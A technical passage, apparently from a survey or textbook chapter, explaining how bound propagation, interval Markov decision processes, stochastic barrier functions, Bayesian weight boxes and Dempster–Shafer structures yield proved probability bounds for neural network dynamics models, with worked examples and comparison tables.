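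Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. In an environment with unknown probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) than classical reinforcement learning agents. So far it handles only decision problems without a changing state, so it doesn't plan with a dynamics model.

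## Probability bounds computed with bound propagation

Bound propagation can also produce lower and upper probabilities. Suppose the dynamics model is a network plus random noise,

x′ = f(x, u) + w,

where w has mean zero and a known distribution. The network then determines the mean of the next state, and the noise determines the spread around it. If CROWN encloses f(x, u) for every state in some region, each mean inside the enclosure corresponds to one possible distribution of the next state. These distributions and their weighted averages form a credal set, and the best and worst means give its upper and lower probabilities.

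### A Gaussian example

Suppose the state is a single number and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that CROWN shows that the next mean lies in [0.2, 0.4] for every current state in the target interval [0, 0.5]. The probability that the next state lands in the target is highest, at 0.988, if the mean is at the target's centre, 0.25, and lowest, at 0.841, if the mean is as far from the centre as possible, at 0.4.

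With a looser bound on the mean, [0.1, 0.5], the worst mean is at the edge of the target, so half of the possible noise values push the state out and the lower probability falls to 0.5. The upper probability stays the same because 0.25 is still a possible mean. If the same bounds apply at every step, the probability of staying in the target for ten steps is between the tenth powers of the lower and upper probabilities.

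| Bound on the mean | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.4] | 0.841 to 0.988 | 0.18 to 0.88 |
| [0.1, 0.5] | 0.5 to 0.988 | 0.001 to 0.88 |

A relaxation error of 0.1 on each side is therefore enough to make the ten-step lower bound useless. Model error has the same effect. If the network's mean may be wrong by up to 0.1, the analysis has to widen [0.2, 0.4] to [0.1, 0.5].

Even exact bounds on the mean can give a wide range of probabilities over ten steps. The model f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x maps the target [0, 0.5] exactly onto [0.2, 0.4], and the true probability of staying in the target for ten steps is about 0.5 to 0.6, depending on the starting state. The lower bound is only 0.18 because it uses the worst mean, 0.4, at every step, as if the state were always at 0.5. Splitting the target in half at 0.25 raises the lower bound because the mean from the left half is at most 0.3. The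 worst-case calculation with two cells gives 0.25 from the left half and 0.21 from the right, and finer cells bring the bounds closer to the true probabilities.

### Interval Markov decision processes

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, apply this idea to models with several state variables and a choice of actions. Each action has its own trained network, and the noise is normally distributed. The method converts the model into an interval Markov decision process, a finite decision process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie between two bounds:

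1. Rotate and rescale the coordinates so that the noise is independent in each one, with a standard deviation of 1. Divide the safe region into a grid of cells in these coordinates, and let one extra state stand for everything outside it.
2. For each cell and action, find linear lower and upper bounds on the network. Evaluate them at the cell's corners and draw a box around the results. This box contains every possible mean.
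3. For each pair of cells, bound the probability of moving from the first to the second. In each coordinate, the possible mean nearest to the second cell's centre gives the upper bound and the furthest gives the lower one, as in the Gaussian example. Multiply the bounds for all the coordinates.
4. Find the actions that maximise the probability of meeting the specification when an imagined adversary picks the worst distribution that the intervals allow.
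5. Split the cells that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty, and repeat.

The specification is a formula in temporal logic, such as "always avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the goal". Step 4 gives a lower bound on the probability of satisfying this formula from each starting cell, and letting the adversary help instead of hinder gives an upper bound. Adams and colleagues prove that the noisy network's true probability under the chosen strategy lies between the two.

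The adversary may choose a new distribution at every visit to a cell, so the credal sets are rectangular. This loosens the bounds somewhat, but the calculation avoids the wrapping effect because it bounds the network for only one step at a time.

The table lists the three case studies, which ran on a laptop processor.

| System | State variables | Final number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear benchmark with two goals and an obstacle | 2 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
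| Car overtaking an obstacle | 3 | About 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Networks with five layers of 100 neurons | 5 | About 15,000 | 2 hours |

For the car, selective splitting produced a grid with about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution, because the method split cells mainly around the corners of the obstacle. For the five-variable system, the method proved that the strategy almost always succeeds from a large part of the region and almost never from another part.

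As with other grids, the number of cells limits the method to a few state variables. The limit is tighter here because step 3 covers every pair of cells, or 225 million pairs per action for 15,000 cells.

### Networks with uncertain weights

The method above treats the trained network as certain, so the noise is the only source of randomness. A Bayesian neural network also represents uncertainty about the network itself by giving its weights a probability distribution. Training updates this distribution with the data to give the posterior. The predictions of networks drawn from the posterior tend to differ where data are scarce.

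Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute a lower bound on the probability that such a model reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. They divide the states into cells and work backward from the final step, at which cells in the goal have the value 1 and all others have the value 0. For each remaining cell, one backward step works as follows:

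1. Choose a threshold v, such as the highest value of any nearby cell at the next time step. The bound is sound for any choice.
2. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and widen it into a box, with an interval for each weight.
3. Propagate the cell, the weight box, the range of the controller's actions and a limited range of noise through the network. Accept the weight box if every cell that the model might then enter has a value of at least v.
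4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many draws, and add up the posterior probability of the accepted boxes, counting any overlap only once.
5. Multiply this sum by v and by the probability that the noise stays within its limits. The product is the cell's new value.

The last factor greatly lowers the bound over many steps. The experiments limit each coordinate's noise to a range that contains it with probability 0.99. With four state variables, this multiplies the bound by 0.99⁴ = 0.96 at every step, so by this formula a cell ten steps from the goal can have a value of at most 0.67. A wider noise range brings the factor closer to 1 but widens the computed boxes.

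Weight boxes also contain little of the posterior probability. One of the models has about 700 weights and biases. If each interval contained its weight with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the box would have a posterior probability of only 0.0009. For the box to have a probability of 0.9, each interval would have to extend almost four standard deviations in each direction, which would make the bounds on the network very loose. Using many smaller boxes helps only if together they cover enough of the posterior.

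In 100 simulated trajectories from the same starting states, a gliding puck reached its goal safely 74% of the time, while the average lower bound on the probability of doing so was 0.44. A simple car and a hovercraft succeeded in every simulation, and their bounds were 0.79 and 0.67. When Wicker and colleagues changed the controllers to maximise the lower bound, the three bounds rose to 0.96, 0.86 and 0.97, and the puck's simulated success rate rose to 99%.

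*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), a longer version, covers 50 steps of a point mass moving around obstacles. The table gives the average lower bound over all cells and the share of cells with a bound above zero, for a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and for one that maximises the bound.

| Obstacle layout | Ordinary: average bound | Ordinary: share above zero | Maximised: average bound | Maximised: share above zero |
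|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.21 | 64% | 0.79 | 81% |
| Three obstacles | 0.19 | 48% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag of triangles | 0.19 | 19% | 0.71 | 91% |

Computing the bounds for a given controller took six hours on 90 processor cores. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and each time step requires another pass over every cell. The 2021 paper's "25-dimensional" car has 23 state variables and two controls, but the proof covers only one time step.

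The average bound fell from 0.81 with one layer of 12 neurons to 0.76 with two layers and 0.62 with three. However, drawing more samples from the posterior raised the three-layer bound to 0.87 and took 1.5 times as long, so much of the drop must come from having too few samples rather than from looser bounds on deeper networks.

The bounds depend on an approximate posterior and are only as reliable as that approximation. With one obstacle and the ordinary controller, the average bound was 0.40 for a posterior from variational inference and 0.21 for one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method. Wicker and colleagues note that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, so the higher bound may come from an overconfident posterior rather than a safer controller.

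A further problem is that the model draws new weights from the posterior at every step, as is common in this literature, while the real system does not change in this way. Suppose the posterior contains two equally probable networks, one predicting a drift of +0.05 per step and the other −0.05. If one of them is right, the state drifts by 5 in 100 steps and certainly hits one of the obstacles at 3 and −3. If the model switches between them at random, most of the drift cancels. The total drift has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the state almost never reaches an obstacle. A valid lower bound for the switching model can therefore greatly overstate the safety of a system with fixed but unknown dynamics.

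### Stochastic barrier functions

A barrier function gives a lower bound on safety over many steps without computing where the state goes at each one. It assigns every state x a number B(x) that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most η on the starting states.
- B is at least 1 on the unsafe states.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B rises by at most β in one step.

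The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least 1 − (η + βN). The proof uses the quantity B(xₖ) + β(N − k), followed until step N or until the state becomes unsafe, whichever comes first. This quantity never rises on average, because B gains at most β per step on average while β(N − k) falls by β. Its final average is therefore at most η + βN. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the state has become unsafe, so the probability of becoming unsafe within N steps is at most η + βN.

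The earlier model x′ = 0.9x + w, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, shows how the choice of B affects the safety bound. The system starts at 0, and states beyond ±1 are unsafe. With B(x) = x², the expected value after one step is 0.81x² + 0.01, which is at most 0.01 above x². So β = 0.01, and the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 0.9 for 10 steps but 0 for 100. With B(x) = x⁴, β is about 0.002 and the bound for 100 steps is 0.8, while the true probability of staying safe for 100 steps is at least 0.998.

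In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) search for degree-4 polynomial barriers for neural dynamics models. They divide the safe region into cells and use α-CROWN to find linear bounds on the network in each one. The third condition must then hold for every state x in the cell and every mean y between the two linear functions at x. Requiring the relevant polynomials to be sums of squares ensures that they can't be negative and allows a semidefinite program to find a valid barrier with the smallest η + βN.

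The linear functions tie the next mean to the current state, which interval bounds do not. For x′ = 0.9x + w and the cell [0.4, 0.5], interval bounds place the mean anywhere in [0.36, 0.45], whatever the current state, so they allow the state 0.4 to move to a mean of 0.45 although the model moves it toward zero. With B(x) = x² and cells 0.1 wide, using interval bounds raises β from 0.01 to 0.0525 and lowers the ten-step safety bound from 0.9 to about 0.48.

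Linear bounds have the same advantage in the experiments. The table gives the lower bound on the safety probability for the finest grid that Mazouz and colleagues tried on each network.

| Model | State variables | Hidden layers | Cells | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.854 | 0.995 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.448 | 0.492 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.193 | 0.599 |
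| Wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.062 | 0.384 |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0 | 0.088 |

These probabilities are less useful than they look because they appear to cover only one time step. The published results do not state the horizon N, but they fit the formula only if N = 1. For the cart-pole, β is 0.385, so the same barrier, which took almost four hours to find, gives a bound of about 0.21 for two steps and no useful bound for three.

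The method works much better with a controller. If the model has an extra input, a linear program computes the value that pushes the state toward the minimum of B, and the controller acts only in cells where B might rise too much. With linear bounds, adding the controller reduced β to 10⁻⁶ in every case and raised the safety bound to at least 0.95 in all but two cases. With β this small, extending the horizon to 1,000 steps would lower the bound by only about 0.001.

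### Dempster–Shafer structures

The methods so far start from a given state or cell. A Dempster–Shafer structure can also describe incomplete knowledge of how likely different starting states are. It is a list of sets with probability masses that add up to 1, and it doesn't specify how each mass is distributed within its set. The lower probability of an event is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside the event, and the upper probability is the total mass of the sets that overlap it.

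Bound propagation can pass each set through a network and keep its mass. Take the earlier example

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1],

and suppose each quarter of the input interval has a mass of ¼. On each quarter, both neurons are stable and CROWN is exact. The output sets are [0, ½], [½, 1] and twice the single point 1. The probability that y is at least ¾ is therefore between ½ and ¾. If x is uniformly distributed, the exact value is ⅝. IBP returns [½, 1½] for each of the last two quarters, so the lower probability drops to 0 while the upper one stays at ¾.

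Éric Goubault and Sylvie Putot use zonotopes as the sets in such structures, so the analysis retains relations between neurons. It provably encloses the output's distribution as long as the input masses are correct and each set's bounds are sound.

*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also allows the masses to be known only within intervals. The copulas in its title describe how inputs depend on one another, which can matter as much as their separate distributions. If two inputs each have a probability of 0.9 of being small, the probability that both are small is 0.81 if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9 if their dependence is unknown.

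Over repeated steps, each set in these structures widens, as any reachable set does, and the noise added at each step multiplies the number of sets. Dividing the noise into ten pieces turns one initial set into ten billion after ten steps. An analysis can merge sets to limit their number, but this loses information.

### Networks trained to output credal sets

Some networks produce credal sets directly. *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) trains image classifiers whose weights are intervals. Interval arithmetic, as in IBP, gives a range of scores for each class, and a modified softmax function turns each range into a lower and an upper probability. The credal set contains all the distributions within these bounds. On tests such as recognising unfamiliar images, the method estimated uncertainty at least as well as Bayesian neural networks and ensembles.

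These credal sets are learned estimates. Training adjusts the weight intervals to make a single representative distribution fit the labels, which does not guarantee that the probability intervals contain the true class probabilities. The output also may not contain the prediction of every ordinary network whose weights lie in the weight intervals, although Wang and colleagues state that it does. Their softmax formula uses the midpoints of the other classes' scores, which can make the probability intervals too narrow. With two classes whose scores both range from −1 to 1, it gives the first class a probability between 0.27 and 0.73, but an ordinary softmax gives 0.88 if the first class scores 1 and the second scores −1. A normalisation step in the larger networks rescales the widths of the intervals separately from their centres, which can also exclude possible values.

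A sound formula would compute the upper limit of a class's probability from that class's highest score and the other classes' lowest scores, and the lower limit from its lowest score and the others' highest. This gives [0.12, 0.88] in the example. With score ranges from CROWN, the same formula would give a proved credal set for a fixed network's class probabilities. It could also bound the distribution over categories that a Dreamer model samples from, since a reachable set can't usefully describe that distribution.

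Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, trains networks to assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. The networks' outputs also define credal sets, which are again learned estimates. Both methods address classification, not dynamics.

### Comparing the methods

For the methods that divide the state space, k in the table is the number of intervals per coordinate and n is the number of state variables. For Dempster–Shafer structures, k is the number of pieces per input.

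| Method | What it assumes | Status of the output | Cost in dimension | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval Markov decision process | A fixed network and a known noise distribution | Proved lower and upper probabilities | kⁿ cells, up to k²ⁿ pairs | One-step errors add up |
| Bayesian weight boxes | A posterior, with new weights drawn at every step | Proved lower probability for that model | kⁿ cells at each time step | Each step multiplies the bound by a factor below 1 |
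| Stochastic barrier function | A fixed network and known noise | Proved lower probability | kⁿ cells in one optimisation problem | Each step subtracts β |
| Dempster–Shafer structure | Masses for sets of inputs | Proved enclosure of the output distribution | kⁿ starting sets | Sets widen, and noise multiplies their number |
| CreINN | Labelled training data | Learned estimate | One interval pass | Not designed for repeated steps |

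For a model with up to about five state variables, an interval Markov decision process seems the best choice. It gives both an upper and a lower bound, so an engineer can tell an unsafe strategy from a loose analysis, and its refinement step concentrates computation where the two bounds differ. A barrier function is a good option when the controller can push the state back hard enough to keep β close to zero, because the time horizon then has little effect on the bound. Bayesian weight boxes account for limited data, but this advantage is weaker for a system with fixed dynamics because the method draws new weights at every step.

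None of the methods with proved probability bounds has handled a system nearly as large as the 72-variable drone swarm that DiffReach analysed with reachable sets. For a model of that size, truncating the noise and computing reachable sets is more practical.
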